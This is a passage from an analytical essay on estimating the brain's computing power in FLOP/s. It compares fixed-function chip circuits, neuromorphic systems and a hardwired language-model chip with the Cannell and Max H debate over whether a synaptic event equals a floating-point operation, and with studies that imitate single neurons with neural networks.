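That leaves the chip's fixed-function circuits as candidates for the missing 1.4 to 1.6 trillion operations. Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia's GeForce 6000 Series* describes the GeForce 6 family, one generation before RSX, as having plenty of fixed-function graphics hardware beside its programmable cores. These circuits did jobs like texture filtering, which blends neighbouring points of an image so it looks smooth on a tilted surface. The most demanding kind of filtering can take around 100 arithmetic operations per lookup, so a chip that does billions of lookups a second soon reaches a trillion operations. Sony could hardly have reached 1.8 trillion without counting these circuits. Exactly what it counted is unknown, because the forum's figure for non-programmable work is just Sony's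 total minus the programmable part.

Microsoft was no stricter in counting its own product's operations. It claimed 1 trillion FLOP/s for the whole Xbox 360, according to Network Computing's *Xbox 360 Takes Gaming Into Server Territory* (2005), but gave its GPU 240 billion when it compared the two consoles' programmable graphics. Part of the difference may come from a second piece of silicon in that GPU. Shimpi (2005), in *E3 2005*, found that it held 192 floating-point units, which handled much of the smoothing of jagged edges.

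The OSnews commenter who discussed 64-bit arithmetic also estimated that fixed-function circuits accounted for at least 70 per cent of the PlayStation 3's total, and concluded, "Floating point operations are happening, but they aren't general-purpose." That seems right. The headline figure included additions and multiplications that the circuits did perform, but that a scientist could not have used to simulate the weather on the console.

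Fifteen years later, Microsoft left such work out of the Xbox Series X's main figure of 12 trillion FLOP/s and reported it separately. The console has circuits for ray tracing, which follows simulated light through a scene and tests where each ray hits an object. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo Australia, the console's system architect, Andrew Goossen, estimated that the shaders would have needed over 13 trillion FLOP/s to do the same job, and put the console's effective total at well over 25 trillion. If the 13 trillion refers to the hardware's peak of 380 billion intersection tests per second, Microsoft was counting each test as about 34 FLOP. Assigning 1 to 100 FLOP to a synaptic event follows the same procedure.

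Goossen's conversion to FLOP/s was uncertain even though he knew exactly what his circuits did, and no one knows exactly what a synapse does. A commenter on TechPowerUp pointed out that the FLOP/s equivalent depends on how efficiently someone writes the software version. Two programs that trace the same rays may need different amounts of arithmetic, so the same circuit can have more than one FLOP/s equivalent.

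Manufacturers accept the loss of flexibility because fixed circuits are cheaper to make and run for a given job. Andrews (2020), presenting the Series X chip for Microsoft, explained that silicon was no longer getting cheaper with each generation and that dedicated engines save area and power. As more of a chip's work moves into such engines, a rating that includes only the shaders covers less of that work.

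### Synaptic operations on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, whose design is closer to the brain's, contain circuits that act as simple neurons and pass spikes to one another. They do most of their computing only when a spike arrives. A programmer chooses the connections, the weights and, on some chips, the rule that each neuron follows. Makers often rate these chips in synaptic operations per second, where one operation applies one synapse's weight to the receiving neuron. IBM rated its 2014 TrueNorth chip at 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. It rates a later chip, NorthPole, which runs conventional neural networks, in ordinary operations at a given precision.

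Hala Point, Intel's largest neuromorphic system, holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, with up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel (2024) lists its synapse and neuron rates separately, at over 380 trillion synapses and 240 trillion neuron operations per second, much as Carlsmith kept separate budgets for synaptic events and firing decisions. Intel also gives a figure of up to 20 quadrillion operations per second when the system runs conventional neural networks.

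The larger rating may include multiplications that the hardware skipped, which would explain why the two ratings seem to conflict. At two operations per MAC, 20 quadrillion operations per second are 10¹⁶ MACs per second, about 26 times the hardware's maximum of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. According to a footnote in Intel's announcement, engineers had removed nine of every ten connections in the network it tested, and only 10 per cent of the neurons were active at a time. The hardware therefore needed to do only about one in a hundred of the full network's multiplications. If Intel counted all of them, the hardware was performing about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, roughly a quarter of its maximum. The Next Platform's *Sandia pushes the neuromorphic AI envelope with Hala Point supercomputer* (2024) accordingly describes the larger figure as "an equivalent".

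Both figures are legitimate. The smaller one measures activity in the hardware, and the larger one is the speed a conventional chip would need if it did not skip any operations. They differ for the same reason that counting every synapse each millisecond gives a total about a thousand times larger than counting only the spikes that arrive.

Hala Point also shows that a system's rate of synaptic operations is a poor guide to its size. Its 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second fall within Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. But the brain has at least 800 times as many synapses, and Intel compares Hala Point's number of neurons to an owl's. The rates are similar because each Hala Point synapse can handle about 3,000 events per second, while a synapse in the brain receives roughly one or fewer.

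### A chip that runs one language model

The Canadian company Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, whose circuits contain the 8 billion weights of a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas reports that the chip produces over 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for one user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* contrasts this design with the usual one, in which a general-purpose accelerator runs the model as software. The HC1 is a large fixed-function circuit, and there are at least three ways to calculate its FLOP/s.

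**Operations a programmer could command.** Nobody can load another model into the circuits that hold the 8 billion weights, or use them to simulate the weather. These circuits perform no freeform operations, so a strict count gives zero. Customers can, however, change how much text the model considers at once and add low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour (CNX Software, 2026). A typical adapter for a model of this size might have 42 million weights. Using each weight once per token, at 17,000 tokens per second and two operations per weight, takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The customer chooses the values of these weights but cannot change the operations the chip performs with them.

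Counting zero operations for the HC1 is still strange, because the same fixed arithmetic serves many purposes. Its users can ask for a translation, a recipe or a piece of code, and they choose the purpose through the text they type instead of through a program.

To produce one token, the model uses nearly every weight in one multiply-accumulate (MAC). At 17,000 tokens per second, 8 billion weights require 1.4 × 10¹⁴ MACs per second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if each MAC counts as two operations. This leaves out some smaller calculations and would be higher if the chip served several users at once. It counts mathematical operations, not multiplier circuits. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven for each weight, while a general-purpose multiplier needs hundreds even at low precision. A circuit that always multiplies by the same known number can be far simpler than one that must multiply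 any two numbers.

The HC1's computing power can be counted as the GPU capacity needed to match its speed, but the result depends on whether the GPU serves many users or one. If an H200 served many users together and ran at its full 16-bit rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s, it could produce the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second with just over a quarter of its capacity. For a single user, it is much slower. Taalas has put the HC1's speed at 73 times that of an H200, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese report *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026). That implies about 230 tokens per second on the GPU, which uses less than half a per cent of its peak arithmetic because it has to fetch the weights from memory for each token. Multiplying one H200's peak by 73 gives a single-user count of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

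| What is counted on the HC1 | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Freeform operations | None | 0 |
| Arithmetic on weights a customer can set | 42 million × 17,000 × 2 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Arithmetic performed | 8 billion × 17,000 × 2 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Peak GPU capacity for the same speed for one user | 73 × 990 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

The last figure is over 250 times the arithmetic the chip performs, although nobody disputes how the chip works. The figure is also partly notional, because each token depends on the one before, so 73 GPUs working together would not simply be 73 times as fast as one. It also depends at least as much on the GPU as on the HC1. For the same model, The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second per user on chips from Cerebras and about 600 on chips from Groq, two companies that design programmable hardware for this kind of work. The HC1 is about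 8 times as fast as the Cerebras chips and about 28 times as fast as the Groq chips, compared with 73 times as fast as the GPU.

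## Whether a synaptic event is comparable to a floating-point operation

Taalas's chip has a different FLOP/s figure depending on whether one counts the arithmetic it performs or the arithmetic its owner can command. In 2023 Jacob Cannell and Max H, two users of the forum LessWrong, argued about the same choice for the brain. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second at low to medium precision. By the end of April a reader had offered a prize for a thorough check of the essay's technical claims, in the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. In the debate that followed, Max H objected that FLOP and synaptic events are different kinds of quantity, and repeated the objection in July, when the organiser announced the winners.

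### What Cannell counts

Cannell uses the usual method of multiplying the number of synapses by how often each one acts. He assumes each synapse acts about once every two seconds, so a brain with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would handle 10¹⁴ events per second. His lower estimate counts each event as one multiplication, and his upper estimate counts it as a handful of operations.

*Brain Efficiency* argues that a synaptic event can amount to more than a single addition, even though a spike either arrives or does not, because the timing of spikes can carry graded values and synapses have short-term mechanisms for decoding them. In the prize discussion, Cannell listed what one event replaces in an artificial network: reading a stored weight, a low-precision MAC, and writing an updated weight back to memory. He thought it easy to refute the view that a synapse does no more than a one-bit AND, which outputs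 1 only if both inputs are 1. Byrnes's account of synapses and dendrites is much closer to that view.

Which of them is right matters a good deal. According to an estimate by Sarpeshkar that Carlsmith cites, an 8-bit digital multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors, while an AND takes about six. Cannell's main evidence is that deep learning works and that artificial networks seem to need weights of roughly 5 to 8 bits to learn. Measurements also suggest that synapses store about five bits of strength, which supports comparing them to weights. But none of this evidence shows that a synapse multiplies anything by that weight.

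### Any numbers, in any arrangement

Max H began with what a FLOP/s rating means. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can accept any two million numbers its format allows every second, add or multiply them in pairs, and return a million results. The rating describes the performance of the whole machine, but saying that a brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second does not imply a comparable capability.

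Max H estimated that a person multiplies floating-point numbers at less than 0.008 FLOP/s, or at least two minutes per multiplication. A brain that handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second gets through more than 10¹⁶ of them in that time, nearly all unrelated to the multiplication. One FLOP may be enough to replace one synaptic event, even though a person's brain goes through more than 10¹⁶ events while performing one FLOP. Max H considered this kind of comparison valid but uninformative.

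Cannell replied that AI systems mostly use their freely chosen numbers to simulate large neural networks, so a device that runs such networks well loses little by being bad at everything else. He added that chip makers had themselves been reducing precision from 32 bits to 16 and then 8, and that he expected them to reach 4.

A rule that counted only fully general arithmetic would be too strict for AI hardware, because it would exclude a GPU's matrix units, which provide most of the FLOP/s that Nvidia advertises. But a matrix unit accepts any matrices, so a programmer can run one network and load a different network's weights a moment later. The freedom to rearrange operations is a matter of degree, and a synapse allows much less of it than even a matrix unit does.

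A programmable machine with enough speed and memory can do a fixed circuit's job, as well as other jobs that the circuit can't do. If one FLOP is enough to model a synaptic event, a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can replace 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, but a brain with that many synaptic events per second can't necessarily do everything the machine can.

### Noise and operating range

Max H also doubted that "multiply-add" describes what a synapse does. Its response is random and only resembles multiplication, perhaps only within a certain range of inputs. Engineers specify how accurate an analog multiplier will be over a stated range of inputs. A circuit of neurons would meet only a much looser specification, which an engineer could also meet with cheaper parts.

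Cannell thought this irrelevant because factories need tight specifications to make the same design over and over, whereas a brain is a single copy that can learn to exploit the quirks of its own components. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that computers might eventually work this way too.

That seems a good answer to the complaint about noise, but it makes the complaint about arrangement worse. If the other synapses on a cell have adjusted to one synapse's errors, that synapse works well only alongside them and would be a poor multiplier anywhere else. That would make it even less of a freeform operation than a component that is merely badly made.

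Noise also affects how many FLOP a synaptic event is equivalent to. If the brain uses 100 noisy events to do what one precise operation could do, a digital replacement needs fewer operations than the brain has events. Carlsmith gives the same reason for thinking that his range may be too high. An engineer in the prize discussion made a similar argument, that a digital system with slightly more precision and fewer redundant synapses could do significantly better on the same power. The engineer also argued that if synapses resolve only four bits, people should have trouble with differences smaller than one part in sixteen. That goes too far, because a neuron adds up many inputs, and averaging 100 independent signals reduces their random error tenfold.

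### Simulating a process and performing it

Max H's best argument compares synapses to a container of gas. Suppose a computer needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to track the gas particles in real time, and someone has proved that no method needs fewer. The particles are still not performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because the arithmetic is done by the computer simulating them. Max H thought that Cannell had mistaken the computation needed to model synapses for computation they perform.

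Cannell answered that one could say this of anything, including a GPU. A physical process counts as a computation only under some mapping from physical states to logical states. In a chip, for example, engineers decided which voltages stand for 1 and which for 0.

All computers need such a mapping, but having one can't be sufficient, because under a contrived enough mapping the gas would be doing arithmetic too. A chip differs from the gas because its intermediate results determine the answer to a problem somebody has set. Brains resemble chips in this respect, since the change in voltage at one cell helps determine whether that cell fires, and eventually what the person says or does. Max H allowed that synaptic operations might do useful work that looks like a multiply-add, and nothing similar is true of colliding particles. The gas example therefore shows that the computation needed to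 simulate a system doesn't in itself measure the work the system performs, but it doesn't show that synapses perform none.

In a literal version of the question, Carlsmith considers how many additions or multiplications the brain physically performs per second. This may have an answer in some places, since the receiving cell's voltage can be said to add up its inputs. Elsewhere, the process may not match any arithmetic operation, and a program might need several FLOP to capture it.

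The range of 1 to 100 FLOP per event therefore mixes operations that describe the synaptic event with operations needed only to simulate it. One addition reasonably describes what happens at the membrane. Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP for the gradual rise and fall of the response are what a program would use to simulate channels that open and close without doing any arithmetic, so they belong in an estimate of the computation a simulator needs. Counting them as operations the brain performs would require evidence that the exact shape of the response matters to the task, and even then the figure of 40 would reflect how the programmer chose to write the equations.

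A chip whose computing power is known can show how large the overestimate might be. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times per second. As Carlsmith points out, an analyst who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of about 200,000. Nobody knows whether a synapse's contribution to computation is more like that of a transistor or a multiplier in the V100. Counting synaptic events could also underestimate the brain's computing power, if a model at the level of synapses leaves out something the brain needs for its tasks.

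### Redundant neurons and idle capacity

Engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial network, or train a smaller network to copy it, with little change in what it does. Max H expected the same of brains, in which case a count of synaptic events would include many that contribute nothing. Max H later said that Cannell still had to show that human thought requires any of his 10¹⁵ synaptic computations.

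There is some evidence for redundancy. Carlsmith cites work by Wärnberg and Kumar suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. If a model could follow those ten variables directly, it might need far fewer operations. But experimenters usually give animals very simple tasks, which might produce simpler activity than the network is capable of. Carlsmith did not work out how much the total would fall, and put this at the top of his list for further research.

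Cases of missing brain tissue provide limited evidence about how much computation the brain needs. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have reportedly had only mild intellectual impairments, though doctors dispute some of the reports. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and, because most of its cells have few synapses each, perhaps a small share of its synapses. Leaving it out may therefore not change a count of synaptic events much. Carlsmith also thought that some tasks, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably depend on the cerebellum.

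Cannell could accept all of this. A student's first neural network probably has many unnecessary units and may waste much of the GPU's time multiplying by zeros, but the GPU's rating stays the same. Cannell regarded utilisation as a matter of software and wanted to rate the brain's hardware the way GPUs are rated.

This answers the objection about redundancy, since it follows normal engineering practice. But Cannell's number uses the average rate of synaptic events, one every two seconds, rather than the maximum rate synapses could reach. The equivalent figure for a GPU would be the number of operations it performed on an ordinary day.

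Rating the brain as engineers rate a chip would start with its top speed. *Brain Efficiency* gives a neuron's upper limit as about 1,000 spikes per second. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, that would mean 2 × 10¹⁷ synaptic events per second if every neuron reached the limit at once. No brain could sustain this, because by Lennie's calculation even an average of 13 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole body has available. If the same ceiling applies to the rest of the brain, its synapses can sustain at most 2.6 × 10¹⁵ events per second, or 26 times the activity that Cannell assumes. The real limit must be well below that, because the body has other uses for its energy. Confusing activity with capacity is therefore a mistake in principle, but it probably changes the total by no more than about a factor of ten.

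### Rewiring and reprogramming

The two sides disagreed most sharply over Max H's suggestion that neurons are harder to repurpose and rearrange than transistors. Cannell thought this was plainly false, because a GPU's circuits never change after it leaves the factory, while synapses grow, shrink, appear and vanish. In his view, the brain combines an FPGA's flexibility with an ASIC's efficiency, at least for deep learning.

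They were talking about different kinds of change:

| Way of changing what a device does | What changes | How long it takes | Who or what decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a new program on a GPU | Instructions and stored numbers | Usually seconds or less | The programmer |
| Loading a new design on an FPGA | Connections between logic blocks | Usually seconds or less | The engineer |
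| Giving a person an instruction | Mainly which neurons are active | Seconds | The speaker, within what the listener can already do |
| Teaching a person a skill | Synaptic weights | Hours to years | The brain's learning rules, acting on experience |
| Growing new connections | Which cells connect | Days to weeks | The same learning rules, and development |

Cannell is right that a brain alters its own hardware and a GPU does not. A GPU does not need to, because its multipliers can operate on any numbers a program supplies. An FPGA does change its connections, but an engineer can specify all of them in advance, replace the whole design and restore the old one afterwards. A teacher can't do this with a pupil, because the pupil's learning rules determine which synapses change, and a new skill usually has to share those synapses with old ones. Structural change is even slower. At the rate observed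 in adult mice, the number of changes would take about a year to equal the number of spines.

People can switch tasks much faster than that. Someone reading a menu can start adding up the bill at once, with hardly any rewiring, because they already know how to do both. This resembles typing a new request into Taalas's chip. In both cases, the task changes but nobody can choose the individual operations.

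Max H also objected that learning in the brain is not much like designing a network and then training it, because evolution did most of the searching for good circuits and DNA contains the rules by which connections form. The size of the genome limits how far this can be true. The human genome holds about 10¹⁰ bits, and Carlsmith quotes Moravec's conclusion that this is too little to specify many of the brain's connections one by one. If 10¹⁴ synapses store about five bits each, they hold 50,000 times as much information as the genome. The genome can still contain the learning rules and the general layout, but experience has to supply most of the detail. This supports Cannell's description of the brain as hardware that configures itself. However, a FLOP/s rating assumes that someone else can configure the hardware, which does not follow from its ability to configure itself.

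Finally, Cannell argued that none of this matters much, because the only advantage of a CPU or GPU over an ASIC is that people can program it after it is made. In his view, anyone who already knows which calculation they want should build a circuit for it, since simulating that circuit on a general machine is wasteful. For example, Taalas's chip runs only one model, but for a single user it runs that model far faster than a GPU does.

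Another commenter pointed out an exception. A dedicated circuit may need separate hardware for each step of a calculation, while a processor can use one adder a million times and needs only enough memory to store the instructions. The programmable design can therefore be better for long calculations on a small machine. Many people who buy computing power also do not know which circuit they want. AI researchers try thousands of designs and discard most of them, which they could hardly do if each one required a new chip. Cannell himself argued that intelligence requires a search through many possible circuits. He thinks the brain does this by changing its synapses. That may well be true, but the brain searches for circuits that serve its owner and cannot be set to search for circuits that someone else wants.

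Max H later explained that the remark about rearranging transistors was about design, meaning that engineers with chip-design software can arrange transistors in more ways than a brain can arrange neurons in a lifetime, or than evolution could try. This may be true, and it could affect how good future hardware becomes, but it doesn't affect how many operations a finished brain performs.

### What "equivalent" could mean

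Carlsmith began his report assuming that people who gave the brain a FLOP/s figure shared a clear idea of what it meant, but he came to doubt this. In his bridge comparison, a builder can work out how many bricks would be enough, but the number "equivalent" to the steel bridge is undefined until the builder explains what it is for. Carlsmith sorted the possible meanings of a FLOP/s figure for the brain into four groups.

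He also applied a test suggested by Paul Christiano: any measure of a brain's capacity should give the right answer when applied to a computer whose FLOP/s is known. For a V100, it should give about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

**The least computation that could do the brain's tasks by any method** is closest to Carlsmith's main question, and it leaves out how the brain works. But the answer depends on the best possible algorithms, which nobody knows. It also fails the test, because a V100 may be running a wasteful program, and a better one could do the same task with fewer FLOP.

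One could define the brain's computing power as **the least computation that could do its tasks in a brain-like way**, but it is hard to say exactly how brain-like the method has to be. A program might divide work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but use an efficient method unlike the brain's within each half. Few people would call that a simulation of a brain.

Even a simple computer has several algorithms, so asking for "the brain's algorithm" does not help. Carlsmith's example is the game Donkey Kong running on a MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. One could reproduce the processor's transistors, its logic gates, its adders or only its overall design, and each choice would need a different amount of computation. Choosing the lowest level leads back to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the V100. Choosing the highest may give too low an estimate, since it allows shortcuts that the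 chip does not use. Nick Beckstead proposed a stricter rule, under which every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and every step in the program to a step in the brain. Carlsmith thought something like this might work, but worried that the result would depend on which steps one treats as basic.

One option is to estimate **the computation used by a system that a search could find**, whether the search is human engineering, machine learning or a process like evolution. Of these, Carlsmith preferred the computation used by the first human-built systems that can do the tasks, because it bears most directly on when such systems will appear. That amount depends as much on the progress of AI research as on the brain.

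**Other analogies with human-made computers.** Most of the argument between Cannell and Max H belongs here, and Carlsmith discusses three versions.

- *Operations per second.* Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so someone who counts arrivals has to explain why those are the right events.
- *FLOP/s that the brain performs.* Read literally, this counts additions and multiplications in the brain's physics. Once it also includes the FLOP needed to capture processes that are not arithmetic, it turns back into an estimate of what a model would need.
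- *The limit of the brain's usefulness.* Imagine a programmer of unlimited skill who can make the device do any task it is capable of. The rating is the number of FLOP/s another computer would need to match the device on the most demanding of those tasks.

The V100 passes the test under the last of these measures. A perfect programmer would already be using every shortcut, so there should be some task on which no other machine could match the V100 with fewer than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The measure also explains why people's slowness at arithmetic is such weak evidence about their brains' computing power. It is based on the task a device does best, while Max H's figure of 0.008 FLOP/s comes from a task that people do especially badly.

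The disputants' positions fit into these families as follows:

| Position | What the number is meant to measure | Family | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | Operations the synapses carry out | Computer analogy: operations performed | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ per second |
| Max H, on ratings | Arithmetic that the whole system can do on request | Computer analogy: usefulness, for arithmetic alone | Below 0.008 FLOP/s |
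| Max H, on redundancy | Computation that human thought cannot do without | Any method | Unknown, perhaps far below 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, main estimate | An amount that is enough for the brain's tasks | Any method, as an upper limit | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more likely than not |
| Carlsmith, appendix | Computation for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse | Brain-like | Median of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

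For the last of these, Carlsmith's appendix gives a 15 per cent chance that less than 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough and a 25 per cent chance that the model would need more than 10¹⁷. Max H praised him for estimating the computation a model would need without making any claim about how much computation the brain performs. Cannell's total is similar because he starts from nearly the same count of synaptic events, so the agreement isn't evidence that the two numbers mean the same thing.

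The limit of usefulness comes closest to what both sides seem to want, because it measures capacity, as Cannell does, and requires that someone can use that capacity, as Max H does. Applying it to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. In one of two possibilities Carlsmith suggests, programming means teaching, talking and giving people things to read, so the limit covers only what a person could learn to do with perfect instruction. A clever program might match everything a person could learn this way with far fewer operations than the brain has synaptic events, since the brain's learning rules may never lead it to its most efficient circuits.

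If programming also includes adjusting the brain's physical variables directly, the limit rises. Someone who could set all 10¹⁴ weights could make the brain run networks chosen so that there are no shortcuts for simulating them. Another computer might then need about one operation for every synaptic event, and Cannell's count would be roughly right as a rating. But Carlsmith would rule out changes that turn the brain into a fundamentally different device, and he did not work out which changes would do that.

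## How much computation one neuron's function contains

Counting one operation, or a handful, for each synaptic event makes sense only if a neuron does little more than add up its inputs. Neuroscientists test this by training an artificial network to predict a neuron's outgoing spikes from its incoming ones. If a tiny network succeeds, the neuron's input-output function must be simple, but if only a large one does, the function may be complicated or the researchers may have picked an unsuitable kind of network.

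### From a single sum to exclusive-or

One artificial unit is enough to imitate a point neuron. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel showed that a more realistic model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex, needs at least two layers of units. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that the units in the first layer correspond to the cell's dendrites. Each passes the sum of its own inputs through an S-shaped curve. An output unit combines the results and applies the cell's threshold.

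Including the branches adds little arithmetic. A cell with 1,000 inputs on 50 branches still needs 1,000 multiplications for the inputs, plus 50 curve evaluations and 50 more multiplications for the branches. But studies of this kind predicted a cell's average firing rate, which is easier to predict than the time of each spike.

In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that dendrites of human cortical neurons can compute the logical function exclusive-or (XOR), responding to input X alone or input Y alone but not to both together. They can do this because they produce a calcium-based spike that is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. A point neuron, which sums its inputs and applies a threshold, can't compute XOR, because if X and Y each reach the threshold separately, their sum reaches it too. The review *Biophysical and computational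 insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* adds that the cell body of the same neuron behaves like an ordinary OR.

The XOR result adds to the list of functions one cell can compute, but it hardly affects an estimate in FLOP/s because a processor computes XOR with one of its simplest instructions.

### Imitating a rat neuron to the millisecond

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) made the best-known attempt to reproduce a neuron's full input-output function, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. Because nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, they imitated a simulated one, a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. The simulation divides the cell into 639 compartments and tracks the flow of ions through 12 kinds of channel in the dendrites. Each compartment receives one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for a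 total of 1,278 inputs.

The incoming spikes were random, and their rates rose and fell over time. The cell received at most about 16,000 spikes per second, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. It produced about one spike per second.

Beniaguev and colleagues trained a temporal convolutional network on these records. For each millisecond, the network takes in a fixed stretch of recent input and predicts the cell's voltage and the probability of a spike. The network that worked had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in all. The 2021 journal version gave a range of five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four to be enough, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units, and people now often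 quote that number as the complexity of a neuron.

The researchers scored the spike predictions by their AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the network gave a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell spiked than to a randomly chosen one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect network scores 1, and the seven-layer network scored 0.9911. It also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body.

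The network can make many wrong predictions despite such a high AUC, because the cell spikes in only about one millisecond in a thousand. At the setting Beniaguev and colleagues chose, the network falsely predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms per second, compared with about one real spike. Many of these false alarms may be near misses, since a prediction one millisecond late counts as both a missed spike and a false alarm.

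Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. An AMPA receptor passes current whenever neurotransmitter binds to it. The current through an NMDA receptor also depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a one-layer network of the same width on the complete cell. Yet a network needed only four units to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a model of a mouse neuron. NMDA receptors seem to make the function hard to imitate mainly when many branches are active in the same cell.

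### From ten million weights to a whole brain

For each millisecond it predicts, a convolutional network uses each of its weights in one multiply-accumulate, provided the program keeps the results it has already worked out for earlier milliseconds. At two operations per MAC and 1,000 steps per second, that gives

**FLOP/s for one neuron = number of weights × 2 × 1,000**

The first layer connects 1,278 inputs to 128 units, so it needs about 164,000 weights for every millisecond of past input it covers. Each later layer connects 128 units to 128 others and needs about 16,000. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, put the whole network at around 10 million weights. At that size, simulating one neuron takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and simulating a brain of 10¹¹ such neurons takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

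At most about 16,000 spikes reach the cell each second, so this is over a million FLOP per synaptic event, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. Carlsmith gave a probability of less than 10 per cent that matching the brain's performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it imitated, which has to solve thousands of equations.

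The number of layers in a network is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it needs. The one-layer network that failed on the complete cell covered 43 milliseconds of input, which takes 1,278 × 128 × 43, or about 7 million, weights, so it needed about 70 per cent as much arithmetic as the seven-layer network. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between the number of layers and the complexity of a network is not obvious.

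Much of the arithmetic is also unnecessary, for the same reason that silent synapses need little computation in other simulations. In any millisecond, at most about 16 of the 1,278 inputs typically carry a spike, so nearly all of the first layer's multiplications are by zero. Beniaguev and colleagues let this layer cover a longer stretch of time than any later one, so it must hold over 60 per cent of the weights. A program that skipped the zeros would bring the brain's total below 10²¹ without changing the network's predictions.

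Others have reached quite different totals from the same experiment. In a forum discussion following St Jules's *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the network had 100,000 weights and arrived at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. The guessed number of weights was too low by a factor of 100. The multiplication was also wrong, because Kokotajlo's 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron times 10¹¹ neurons is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

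### Human and rat neurons on the same test

The cell in that experiment came from a rat, so a human neuron might need more. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues at the Hebrew University and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, compared the two species. All three researchers from the earlier experiment worked on it. PNAS published the study in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

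Instead of looking for the smallest network that could imitate each cell, they gave every cell the same network, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it did. A lower AUC means that the cell is harder to imitate. They converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

**FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2**

The index is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. Aizenbud and colleagues applied it to simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three per species from each of four levels of the cortex. They adjusted the random input so that every cell fired about once per second, because differences in firing rate could have affected the score.

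The human cells scored 0.3803 on average and the rat cells 0.2244. According to *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's public collection of the trained networks, the lowest human score was 0.3146 and the highest rat score was 0.2510, so the two groups did not overlap. The layer with the highest average was layer 5 in rats and layer 2/3 in humans. Layer 2/3 is nearer the surface of the brain, and it is thicker relative to layer 5 in humans than in rats.

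The total surface area of a cell's dendrites explained 74 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.74), while the number of dendritic segments between two forks explained only 29 per cent. Surface area and the length of the longest such segment together explained 81 per cent, and adding two more features raised this to 88 per cent. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest that a large dendritic tree with long stretches between forks lets different regions work semi-independently. This fits earlier modelling in *Biophysical and computational insights*, in which a human layer 2/3 cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven surges at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

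The fits with several features deserve some caution, because the team chose from 58 features to explain only 24 scores. The team notes that 23 features explain the scores completely, but a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can fit any 24 numbers exactly.

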